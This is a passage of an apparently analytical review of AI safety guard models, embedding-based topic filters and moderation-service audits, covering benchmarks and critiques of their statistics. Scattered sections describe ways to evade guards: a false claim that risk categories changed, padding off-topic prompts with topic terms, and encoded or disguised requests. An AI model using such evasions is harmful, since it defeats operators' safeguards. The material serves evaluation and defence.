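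Yu and colleagues removed a random half of the categories from several taxonomies, including some from other organisations, and tested how well models recognised unsafe items that no longer had a category. The 7-billion-parameter version of ProGuard had an F1 between 0.57 and 0.68, compared with 0.32 to 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.15 to 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two general models tended to force unsafe items into one of the remaining categories.

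ProGuard's lead is less impressive against a trivial baseline. If half the unsafe items lack a category, a guard that always outputs "no category fits" would score an F1 of 0.67, because it would find all of those items and be right half the time. ProGuard scored below that on five of the seven test sets. It clearly doesn't give that output every time, since it assigned the right category to 77% of the text items labelled under its own taxonomy, but its ability to tell listed harms from unlisted ones looks modest. The two models it was compared with date from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison also provides little evidence about current models.

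Naming the missing category was even harder. Yu and colleagues scored each proposed name from 0 to 100 by comparing its embedding with those of several synonyms for the correct name. ProGuard averaged between 6 and 33, depending on the test set. Gemini scored higher on two of the seven test sets, even though ProGuard had been trained on this score. The scoring is strict, since names below a similarity threshold score zero, but an editor should still treat the proposed names as hints.

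The same study also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 on Aegis 2.0, a dataset with its own categories. The model had an F1 of 0.77 at separating safe prompts from unsafe ones, but it chose the right category for only 25% of the unsafe items. An auditor who traced its decisions by category code would often reach the wrong part of the policy, even when the decision was right.

Like a closed-world rule program, the Ant Group guard described in *SingGuard* (2026) may label a risk safe if the policy doesn't cover it. Blocking the content instead would leave the user with no policy clause to contest. Sending unlisted cases to a human reviewer avoids both problems, if the guard can identify them reliably.

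### Categories from official policies

Hiding a category from a guard creates an artificial gap. To look for real gaps, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, collected more than 150 official documents, including platform rules, company codes of conduct and laws. They extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules, then had language models with weak safety training write messages that broke each rule. For each violation, they also generated a harmless message on the same subject. They tested 19 guards on the resulting set of more than 100,000 examples.

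The table gives the F1 scores of five of the guard models in five areas. Because half the examples are harmless, a guard that flagged everything would score about 0.67.

| Guard | Messaging and posting | EU data protection law | Finance | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
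| Omni-Moderation | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.59 |
| WildGuard | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Performance also varied across a single platform's rules. Instagram's policies forbid both hate speech and identity misrepresentation, but the 19 guards averaged 0.72 on the first and 0.27 on the second. Most guards also had more missed violations than false flags. On social media, an average of 70% of their flags were correct, but they caught 48% of the violations.

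A guard can score low because it wasn't designed for the categories being tested. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of the finance violations, but its main categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, not financial misconduct such as insider trading. A bank that relied on it would still miss such violations.

Newer versions of Llama Guard improved in some categories and got worse in others. On Instagram's rules, the average score rose from 0.29 in version 1 to 0.61 in version 4, and the score on misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69. The score on hate speech slipped from 0.78 in version 3 to 0.73 in version 4. The share of data protection violations caught fell much further, from 60% in version 2 to 3% in version 4. An operator who upgrades the model therefore changes what the policy covers in practice, even if its text stays the same.

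Kang and colleagues also argue that larger guards are not always better, partly because the smallest Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion-parameter version (0.485 against 0.423). But the small model caught only about half the violations in every area, and about half its flags were correct. Tossing a coin would give the same result on this test, so the gap in scores has more to do with how F1 is calculated than with model size.

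### Policies supplied at run time

A guard that reads its policy with each message can, in principle, enforce a new rule as soon as someone writes it. *SafePyramid*, the benchmark whose rules may not contain vague words, tests how well models apply such policies. It has 1,000 conversations between users and chatbots, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model must list every rule the conversation breaks, usually about six.

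At the first level, a policy has about 16 rules, each of which the model can judge separately. The second level adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. In one example, a rule requires the chatbot to say that its guidance on using someone's social media posts is not legal advice. An exception waives this when the user is under deadline pressure, but then requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers approve. The third level has about 33 rules, written in the terms of an invented framework so that the model can't rely on prior knowledge of privacy or fraud.

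The table shows how often models listed exactly the right rules in tests from June 2026. In the last two rows, the model judged one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions and conditions already attached.

| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
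| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had the best averages among the models that read the whole policy. Newer models probably score higher. The percentages leave out cases that a model refused to judge, which were 8% of all cases for GPT-5.5.

Exact matching understates how well these models judge a single rule. If GPT-5.5's errors were independent, it would need about 96% accuracy on each rule to get all 16 right in 54% of cases. The same accuracy over 29 rules would produce a perfect list in about 33% of cases, close to its actual 35%. The longer list could therefore explain most of its drop at the second level, although exceptions were the largest source of error there for most models. At the third level, its accuracy per rule falls to about 94%.

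The same calculation doesn't explain gpt-oss-safeguard's low score. It predicts a perfect list in about 18% of cases at the second level, but the model produced one in 2%. When the model received one rule at a time, that rose to 42%, so it can apply an exception once someone has attached the exception to the right rule. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding about relations between rules and strengthens the case for writing those relations down separately.

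Errors in the benchmark's labels would lower every score. Three language models voted on each label, and human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked. If 1% of the labels were wrong, about 28% of the third-level answer keys would contain at least one error.

GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook claims that the chatbot had only reported or denied for claims it endorsed. Models also wrongly applied exceptions because one phrase in the conversation matched, even though the rest of the conversation ruled the exception out. Adding an exception to a policy may therefore affect cases that the exception doesn't describe.

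### When someone changes a rule

Two tests in *YuFeng-XGuard* are directly relevant to whether policy edits have predictable effects. The first adds a category to an online marketplace's policy, covering goods that the marketplace prohibits or restricts. The second widens or narrows a built-in category. For example, an operator might narrow "Medicine" to texts that encourage people to buy prescription drugs through unofficial channels, and allow everything else the category used to cover.

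| Guard | New category: violations caught | New category: flags that were correct | Changed category: violations caught | Changed category: flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 64% | 99% | 95% | 52% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 84% | 99% | 89% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 91% | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 32% | 99% | 4% | 50% |

The first three models missed some violations of the new category but rarely flagged anything else. When a category's wording changed, they caught nearly all violations but also flagged much that the new wording allowed. If half the items in the second test were permitted, gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly flagged about 88% of them and YuFeng-XGuard about 48%.

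Both patterns would make sense if the models fall back on what they learned about harm in training. A model may miss an advertisement for restricted goods, despite the new rule, because it looks innocent, and may keep flagging questions about medicines after the operator has narrowed the category because they look risky. The effects of an edit that permits something would then be less predictable than those of an edit that forbids something, and over-refusal would be hard to fix by rewriting the policy.

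Alibaba built both tests and trained its guard, YuFeng-XGuard, on similar edits, in which a larger model wrote rules that either preserved or reversed an earlier verdict. That gives YuFeng-XGuard an advantage over gpt-oss-safeguard. Even so, Qwen3-32B, a general model without special safety training, did slightly better than YuFeng-XGuard on both tests when it could reason before answering, though this took more computation.

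Ant Group's benchmark for *SingGuard* separates edits that should change a verdict from edits that should not. It contains 2,000 examples, with 500 in each of four groups:

- The original rule against the content is gone, but a new rule forbids it, so the verdict should stay "unsafe".
- The content was safe and the new rules don't concern it, so the verdict should stay "safe".
- The original rule is gone and nothing replaces it, so the verdict should change to "safe".
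- The content was safe but a new rule forbids it, so the verdict should change to "unsafe".

Each policy also includes rules unrelated to the content. A guard that ignored the policy and always gave the original verdict would be right in the first two groups and wrong in the others, for an accuracy of 50%.

In Ant Group's tests of changing policies, SingGuard reached an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 65% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of similar size. If the four groups count equally, SingGuard could have reached 74% by getting every unchanged verdict right and following only 48% of the changes, or by following more changes and making more mistakes elsewhere. For an auditor, the share of changes it followed matters more than the average.

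Editing a guard model's prompt avoids the problem of R²-Guard's jointly fitted rule weights, but the model's training still limits how much the new text can change its verdicts.

One attack in the study by Kang and colleagues adds to a message a false statement that the risk categories have changed. They combined this attack with others and tested the five strongest guards on violations that all five had previously caught. The combined attacks got 20% of these violations past WildGuard and 93% past the larger Granite Guardian. The published rates don't isolate the effect of the fake policy change. Guards that take their policy from the prompt could be especially vulnerable to it, because they are trained to change their verdicts when the rules change.

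### Whether the stated reason matches the verdict

A guard can follow an edited policy and still give a misleading reason for its verdict. YuFeng-XGuard writes its category code first, and the operator can stop it there to save time. Any explanation comes after the code, so it can't have influenced the verdict.

*YuFeng-XGuard* gives an example in which the guard's explanation differs from the operator's rule. The operator had banned a list of goods that included wildlife and hunting tools, and a user asked for marketing points for a mousetrap that could also catch weasels. The guard flagged the request under the new category with a confidence of 0.67. Its explanation mentioned wildlife protection laws, local licensing and missing ecological safeguards, none of which appeared in the rule. A seller might therefore reply that the trap was legal and licensed, which would not settle whether the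 rule banned it.

The Alibaba researchers tried to remedy this by making the model explain itself before deciding. With ordinary training, the change slightly lowered F1 on all eight groups of tests, for instance from 0.81 to 0.78 on chatbot replies. They suggest that the model's reasoning didn't reliably support its verdicts and may have distracted it. Extra training that rewarded correct verdicts largely removed the disadvantage. They still released the version that decides first, because it is faster and gained little from the extra training.

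SingGuard also begins with "safe" or "unsafe", but in its slow mode it then checks the content against each rule before giving a final answer. Its developers were concerned that, after the first stage of training, the reasoning might "simply rationalize" the opening word. In the second stage, they therefore stopped rewarding the opening word directly and rewarded the final answer, which could overrule it. But in a faster mode, SingGuard skips the reasoning whenever it is confident in the opening word. This could cause errors after a policy edit, because a model may be most confident where a new rule contradicts what it learned in training.

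LEG explains its verdicts more simply, by highlighting words. Islam and Surdeanu tested these explanations by hiding the three words that LEG had marked most confidently. The F1 of LEG's largest version fell from 0.88 to 0.38 on Aegis 2.0. On WildGuardMix it fell only from 0.88 to 0.78, so LEG could usually reach the same verdict there without those words.

Islam and Surdeanu take these drops as proof that the explanations are faithful. But hiding "kill" in "how to kill someone" also removes the evidence of harm, so any good classifier might change its output, whichever words it had highlighted. Hiding the same number of other words would have been a useful comparison. Even a faithful highlight shows only which words mattered, not which rule the user broke.

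## Tests of embedding checks at a topic boundary

LEG's highlighted words give a user something specific to dispute. A check that compares embeddings may give only a score, but it appeals to an operator who wants to keep an assistant on its subject. The bank could never list everything its assistant shouldn't discuss, but it could easily collect a hundred real customer questions about accounts and cards.

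### Three ways to draw the boundary

The simplest check compares each message with the mean of the allowed examples, known as the centroid. If the N allowed examples have embeddings e₁ to e_N, the centroid is

C = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

and the check refuses a message with embedding q if cos(q, C) is below a threshold T. Suppose there are only two allowed examples, with embeddings (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their centroid is (0.8, 0.4). A message at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.98 to the centroid, and a message at (0, 1) has a similarity of 0.45. A threshold of 0.7 allows the message at (0.8, 0.6) and refuses the one at (0, 1).

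A linear classifier instead refuses the message if its score, w · q + b, is negative. One common way to choose w and b is a support vector machine (SVM), which finds the boundary with the widest gap between the allowed examples and the others. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) points out that cosine similarity gives every dimension of the embedding the same weight. A linear classifier can learn to give more weight to the dimensions that matter for the task.

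The centroid check is a linear classifier, like the SVM. Scaling q to length 1 doesn't change its cosines, and the check then refuses a message when q · C/|C| − T is negative, so w = C/|C| and b = −T. The centroid check computes w only from allowed examples, while the SVM also uses examples of what to refuse.

A check can also compare the user's message U with the system prompt S, the text in which a developer describes the assistant's job. It computes a score F(S, U) for how likely U is to be off topic, given S. In the crudest version, the score depends only on the cosine between the embeddings of S and U. The bank would then need only a sentence such as "You answer questions about accounts and cards", with no examples.

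### The export-control study

*Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* (Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, January 2026) directly compares the centroid check with the SVM. The checks are meant to protect a Japanese chatbot that answers questions about export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad. Without a filter, people could use the chatbot's language model for their own purposes at the host's expense.

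The training data contained 86 questions, such as "What kind of satellites are regulated?", written by an expert who handles enquiries from academics. Another 86 prompts came from a Japanese test set for assistants and ranged from dangerous requests to harmless questions, such as what kind of disorder ADHD is. The researchers tested the checks on the remaining 34 prompts from that set and on 336 from a second set, AnswerCarefully. They used five embedding models and gave each centroid check the threshold that was most accurate on the training questions.

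The researchers tested whether users could disguise an unrelated prompt by adding one to five random export-control terms to it. The table shows how many of the 336 prompts each check still refused.

| Embedding model | Centroid, one term | Centroid, five terms | SVM, one term | SVM, five terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Gemma 2 | 98.5% | 100% | 98.2% | 51.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 97.0% | 70.2% |
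| Multilingual E5 | 55.1% | 8.9% | 98.2% | 68.5% |
| Japanese BERT | 71.4% | 58.3% | 96.4% | 64.3% |
| Sentence-BERT | 78.0% | 19.6% | 89.3% | 56.5% |

The centroid check resisted added terms better than the SVM only with the Gemma 2 model, although Rzepka and colleagues conclude that it is the more resistant check. With the other four models, the SVM refused more prompts in 38 of 40 comparisons across the two test sets. The researchers suggest that extra terms dilute a message and move it away from the tight centre of the topic, but can move it across an SVM's boundary. The geometry doesn't guarantee this, since both checks divide the same space with a linear boundary, and with most of the models the added terms evidently moved messages towards the centre.

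The study gives no refusal rates for the plain Japanese prompts, so it is unclear how many of the prompts that passed the E5 centroid check with one added term would have passed without it. The closest available test used English translations of the 34 prompts, with no terms added. The SVM refused 33 or 34 of them with every model. The centroid check refused all 34 with three of the models, 28 with BGE-M3 and 27 with Sentence-BERT. One of those three models was the Japanese-only BERT, which may place any English sentence far from its Japanese examples, in which case it would also refuse an English question about satellites.

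The tests did not measure such false refusals, because all 86 legitimate questions went into the training data and the tests contained only prompts that the checks should refuse. A check that refused everything would have scored 100% throughout. This makes the Gemma 2 centroid result hard to interpret. If extra technical terms push a message away from the centre, the check might also refuse a long, detailed question from an honest exporter.

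The samples are also small. At 95% confidence, a perfect score on 34 prompts is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%, and a perfect score on 336 with a rate of up to about 1%. The SVM's fall from 98% to 51% with Gemma 2 is far too large to be due to chance. But all the results use the same 86 legitimate questions, and a different set might rank the models differently. The study shows that added terms can defeat most of these checks, but not which check a host should use, because that depends on how many real questions each one rejects.

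### Two alternatives that the study did not test

Rzepka and colleagues also dismiss word lists as too easy to evade and knowledge graphs as having shown limited success, but they tested neither as a filter. A word list that allowed any message containing an export-control term would necessarily fail the added-terms test, so they have good reason to reject that design. But an operator can combine a word list with embedding checks. API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails*, the documentation for a commercial gateway, presents similarity checks as a complement to keyword matching, which is cheaper and more predictable.

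The case against knowledge graphs rests on an earlier question-answering experiment. In *Effectiveness of Security Export Control Ontology for Predicting Answer Type*, Rzepka and Obayashi (2025) built an ontology of over 7,000 nodes from Japanese regulations and glossaries. They gave three OpenAI models 116 questions along with relevant parts of the ontology. The models had to predict the answer type, such as "applicable" or "requires confirmation", and list the regulation categories involved.

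The graph improved all three models' predictions of the answer type but made all three worse at listing the categories. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the answer type, for instance, rose from 11% to 34%, while its F1 on the categories fell from 0.37 to 0.26. This result has little bearing on whether a graph could be used to distinguish an export-control question from one about ADHD, which is a much easier task.

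The 116 questions would have been useful for measuring false refusals. One describes a laser module's wavelength, output and power density, then cites the relevant article and asks whether it applies. It is very different from "What kind of satellites are regulated?", but a good filter would have to allow both.

### Comparing a message with the assistant's purpose

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built a detector for off-topic messages that works for any assistant with a clear purpose. The project came from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, which needed a filter before its chatbots had any user messages to train it on. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, half of them off topic, and trained the detector on a small part of them.

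The table compares two trained models with simpler methods on about 17,000 invented pairs of system prompts and messages that were not in the training data. One model embeds the system prompt and the message separately, then compares the embeddings. The other, a cross-encoder, reads both texts together from the start.

| Method | Flags that were correct | Off-topic messages caught |
|---|---|---|
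| Cosine similarity to the system prompt | 97% | 42% |
| Nearest of six example messages | 94% | 63% |
| Trained model, separate embeddings | 99% | 95% |
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify | 95% | 99% |

Plain cosine similarity missed more than half of the off-topic messages. A different threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false flags, so the 42% partly reflects where the researchers set it. Even so, similarity is a poor measure of relevance. A request for a poem about banking shares more words with a description of a bank's assistant than "My card got swallowed" does, even though only the message about the card is on topic.

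The trained models' near-perfect scores overstate their ability, since GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test messages. Both models also did well on sets written by other language models. The researchers then used JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful and harmless requests from outside the project. They paired each request with a random system prompt and counted only the harmful ones as off topic. The model with separate embeddings caught 82% of these, and 84% of its flags were correct. If the two kinds of request were equally common, it flagged only about 16% of the harmless ones. But a harmless request paired with a random system prompt is usually off topic too, so the model should have flagged most of them. It seems to have learned to detect something about harm or tone, and to be worse at judging topic than the first test suggests.

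This design helps an auditor because the boundary is a written sentence. A user whose question is refused can read the assistant's purpose and argue that her question falls within it. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes little sense for an assistant with an open-ended purpose, such as general chat.

### Small classifiers for harmful prompts

Embedding checks can also test for harm instead of irrelevance. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings* (Zheng, Rana and Stolcke, 2024) describes an early example for chat assistants. The researchers first trained the embedding model to place prompts of the same category close together, then trained a small classifier on the embeddings. The resulting guard has 67 million parameters and reached an F1 of 0.89 on Nvidia's AEGIS test set, matching WildGuard, which is about a hundred times larger.

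The F1 score does not measure how well the guard detects requests about fraud, which would matter to the bank. The training data had one example about fraud and the test data had none, so the guard could have missed every such request without lowering its score. Developers also could not add their own topics, a limitation that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) puts seven simple classifiers on top of a 33-million-parameter embedding model. The fastest takes about 38 milliseconds per prompt, compared with a published figure of 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2. The most accurate caught 95.9% of harmful prompts at its default probability threshold of 0.25.

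Reflex-Guard's results depend partly on a written rule, which finds and decodes encoded text before the system computes the embedding. With this rule, it caught all 100 encoded prompts in a test, and without it only 7%. The classifier missed all 60 prompts from a family of attacks that wrap a harmful request in a harmless-looking setting. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.03, it caught all of them, but it caught only 58% at 0.05 and none at 0.07.

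Ahmed and colleagues say that the lower threshold wouldn't wrongly flag harmless prompts, because none of the 2,000 in their test scored above 0.027. Their other figures contradict this. If the classifier caught 95.9% of the 2,568 harmful prompts and 95.2% of its flags were correct, it must have wrongly flagged about 124 harmless ones, each with a score of at least 0.25. They also report that most of the disguised attacks scored between 0.019 and 0.023, in which case a threshold of 0.03 would have missed them. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the lower threshold's effect on harmless prompts is unknown.

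The test set may have been easy as well. All the harmless prompts came from one collection, while the harmful prompts came from others and included 800 in Bengali. If the harmless collection contained no Bengali, a classifier could have done well on those 800 by flagging any prompt in that language.

### A direction inside a language model

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, apply a linear classifier to the activations of a language model, the numbers that each of its layers computes while reading a prompt. Their method has three steps:

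1. For each layer, they use a few hundred labelled prompts to find the direction that best separates safe from unsafe ones. This is the difference between the two groups' mean activations, adjusted for how much the activations vary within each group.
2. They test each layer's direction on another 100 prompts and keep the layer that separates them best.
3. They train a linear classifier on that layer's activations and leave the language model unchanged.

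The researchers tested the method on several benchmarks, including the policy benchmark by Kang and colleagues. With a small Llama model, the classifiers reached an F1 of 0.99 on finance, 0.98 on EU data protection law and 0.79 on messaging. Granite Guardian, the strongest of the guard models on these three, scored 0.88, 0.80 and 0.70.

This comparison heavily favours the new method. Each classifier was trained on 500 examples from the area it was tested on, while the guard models used their makers' categories. The finance examples may also be easy to tell apart, since BERT's activations gave an F1 of 0.96. The results suggest that a few hundred labelled examples of a specific policy can be more useful than a large general-purpose guard. The method was weakest on ToxiGen, a set of implicitly hateful statements, where its best average F1 was 0.74. If half of those statements are hateful, flagging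 all of them would give an F1 of 0.67.

Ermellino and colleagues also claim that the direction plays a causal part in how the model represents safety. To test this, they took the activations h of prompts that the classifier had correctly flagged, subtracted a multiple α of the direction, and gave the result back to the same classifier. Nearly all the verdicts changed to "safe". But if ŵ is w scaled to length 1, the classifier's new score is

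w · (h − αŵ) + b = (w · h + b) − α|w|

so the score has to fall as α grows, whatever the direction means. Subtracting a random direction had almost no effect, as one would expect, because random directions in a large space are nearly at right angles to w. A real test would change the activations while the language model is running and see whether its own answers change. As it stands, the experiment gives an auditor no reason to treat the direction as the model's concept of harm.

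### Why a threshold does not carry over

An operator who replaces the embedding model can't keep the old threshold. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared six embedding models on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. A cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one model and 84.5% with another. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 out of 1 for one model and 0.19 for another.

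Training crowds embeddings into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts can have a high cosine. Their cosine would be near 0 if embeddings were spread evenly in all directions. The width of the cone depends on how each model was trained, so different models rank pairs by similarity in mostly the same order but give them different cosines. *G-IdiomAlign* (2026) describes the same pattern for idioms in different languages. In *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026), the best thresholds for comparing pieces of code differed by a factor of up to 1.73.

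Tacheny's remedy is to leave the embeddings alone and translate each model's cosine s into the human scale, for example with the curve

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where a and b come from pairs that people have rated. The curve always rises, so it never changes the order of two pairs. Before this correction, between 29% and 73% of the pairs that passed a threshold of 0.8 were ones that people also rated at least 0.8. Afterwards the range was 80% to 85%.

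The correction can't remove every difference, because any two of the models put 8% to 15% of comparisons in opposite orders. The new scale also reflects the instructions the raters followed. The bank would need ratings of whether two messages deserve the same treatment under its policy, rather than whether they mean similar things.

An auditor therefore cannot interpret the bank's threshold of 0.78 without knowing the exact embedding model. If the supplier updates that model, the boundary could move even though the policy, the examples and the threshold stay the same. Rzepka and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a new threshold for every model.

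### Rule By Example

A rule attached to each example might make such a check easier to follow. Clarke, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Rule By Example*, tried this for hate speech. Their rules are simple, such as a test for whether a post contains a certain word, and each comes with at least one real post that it correctly flagged. One network embeds the example posts of whichever rules match a new post, and another embeds the new post itself. Training minimises

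L = ½ [Y D² + (1 − Y) max(m − D, 0)²]

where D is the cosine distance between the two embeddings, Y is 1 for a hateful post and 0 for a harmless one, and m is a fixed margin. For a hateful post, the loss grows with distance, so training pulls the post towards the examples. For a harmless post, there is a loss only if the distance is less than m, so training pushes the post away. The system can thus learn that a post is harmless even though it contains a listed word.

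On three datasets, the method reached F1 scores of 0.84, 0.60 and 0.48. A classifier built on the same language model but without the rules scored 0.82, 0.58 and 0.46, and the general list of rules on its own scored 0.72, 0.23 and 0.29. Adding the rules therefore raised the learned model's score by only 0.02 on each dataset, while the method beat the rules alone by 0.12 to 0.37.

After the system flags a post, it looks up the matching rules and the nearest example posts. Clarke and colleagues call this "rule-grounding" and say that it traces a prediction back to its rule. Their own examples show that such a citation can explain little. A complaint about "so many gay people" on a television show matches a rule that looks for the words "so" and "gay", which would also match a cheerful post about a Pride parade. Another post uses a common insult, and the example given to explain the flag is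 a joke about tuna that contains the same word.

When a post matches no rule, as is the case for many hateful posts, the system compares it with randomly chosen examples. If it does this in use as well as in training, the same post could get a different verdict on another day, and the example cited afterwards might not have influenced either verdict.

### Whether a nearest example is a reason

Some checks do base their verdict on the nearest examples. The guard in *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) compares a prompt's embedding and activations with those of 50 labelled prompts and decides by the nearest ones. An operator can adapt it to another subject just by replacing the 50 prompts. Mindgard, the company behind it, says the labelled prompts represent the boundary that the guard should enforce.

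An auditor can test whether a cited example mattered by deleting it and running the check again. In a guard like kNNGuard, the verdict may well change. In a centroid check with 86 examples, each example contributes only 1/86 of the mean, so citing the nearest one would be misleading. Rule By Example finds its citation in a separate search after the verdict.

Even when an example did decide the matter, it doesn't show which similarity counted. The bank's example 212 asks how a skimmer works and where to buy one. The customer asked only how skimmers work, and the record doesn't show whether matching that half of the example was enough to block her. By contrast, a judge who relies on an earlier case is expected to say which of its facts matter, so the losing side can argue that those facts are missing from its own case.

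A reviewer can therefore use a nearest example to see where to look and what to remove, but the example does not by itself give a reason for blocking a message. To supply one, the bank's maintainers would have to record which clause number 212 illustrates and which feature makes it a violation, such as asking where to buy a device. The system would then have to check that a new message has that feature before blocking it, which would make the example a predicate. A topic boundary needs less of this work, because "your question is not about export controls" is already a claim that a user can dispute.

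## Outside audits of classifiers and word lists

The builder of an embedding check can delete an example and see whether the verdict changes. An outsider usually can't, because the examples, the model and the threshold are on a company's servers. But anyone with an account can send messages to a commercial moderation service and record its verdicts, which is how auditors get most of their evidence.

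| Method | Learned classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|
| Send messages that differ in one detail | Shows whether that detail changes the verdict | Reading the list usually answers the question |
| Compare error rates by group | Shows whether mistakes fall mostly on some groups | Needs the same test, since the list doesn't show how often harmless texts use each word |
| Repeat a query | Shows whether the verdict is stable | The verdict stays the same until someone edits the list |
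| Train rival models | Shows whether an equally good model would disagree | There is nothing to train, but the auditor can compare the list with another editor's |

If the operator keeps the word list secret, an auditor has to test it from outside like a classifier.

### A taxonomy of test cases

Overall accuracy does not show which kinds of message a classifier gets wrong. A functional test suite does, by sorting test messages into a written taxonomy of the skills a check needs. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), the best-known suite, covers 29 skills. The researchers chose them after reviewing earlier studies and interviewing civil society groups. For example, one group of test messages expresses hate with profanity, and others misspell the hateful words.

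Many of the harmless test cases closely resemble hateful ones. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example of "I hate women" and "I hate pizza". A classifier that blocks both is probably responding to the word "hate" regardless of its target. A word list containing "hate" would also block both, but a reader could predict that from the list without running the test.

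The audit supplies the taxonomy, so the classifier needs no explicit structure of its own. Grounding is also easier than in a rule program, because people wrote each message to fit its category. But a suite can reveal only the failures that its authors thought to test. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, leaves out reclaimed slurs and slurs with innocent second meanings because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. A classifier could therefore pass in a language that has such slurs without being tested on them.

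Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, used HateCheck to test whether models treat groups equally. They took 421 templates that exist in seven versions, each naming a different group, such as women, Muslims or immigrants. For each group g, they calculated an excess error:

Δ_g = average over templates t of [e_tg − (1/6) Σ e_th]

Here e_tg is 1 if the model misjudges the version of template t about group g and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers the other six groups. If a model misses "I really can't stand [group] like you" only when the group is women, the template contributes 1 for women and −1/6 for every other group.

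All four language models in the test had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless messages) above 0.95. But Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4's output described one missed statement as "personal dislike toward a specific individual", but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. A word list would probably miss all seven versions of the sentence, because none contains a forbidden word.

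Wang and Song then added HateCheck's written definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The excess for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek. Neither drop was statistically significant, though the experiment can't rule out a real improvement. For immigrants, Hy4's excess misses rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4's output cited this omission. HateCheck's test cases do treat immigrants as a protected group, so a careful reader could have found the conflict between its definition and its labels without running a model.

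GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. This comparison is misleading because most of those errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the suite includes for only some groups. On identical templates, the excess for statements about Black people was 3.6 points.

A failed test can also mean that the classifier and the test suite follow different policies. All four models disagreed with HateCheck's labels on 26 cases, 24 of which were abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck doesn't count as protected, such as "You are human garbage". HateCheck labels these 24 cases as not hateful because they don't attack a protected group, but a platform that bans all personal abuse would want them flagged.

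### Five commercial services

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and Perspective API from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. They sent about five million queries in 2024, using four datasets in which half the texts were hateful. The table shows the results for two of them. ToxiGen contains mostly implicit hate and is partly machine-written, and Civil Comments comes from the comment sections of news sites.

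| Service | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: hateful missed | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Perspective API | 1.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

OpenAI's 33.2% is probably an error. Hartmann and colleagues also report that OpenAI's accuracy on ToxiGen was 70.3%, which would mean it missed about 54% of the hateful texts. The other services' figures are consistent.

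Some of the misses came from the threshold. Perspective API missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen texts, but its area under the ROC curve was 0.83, which means it scored a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts but also flagged more harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on choosing thresholds.

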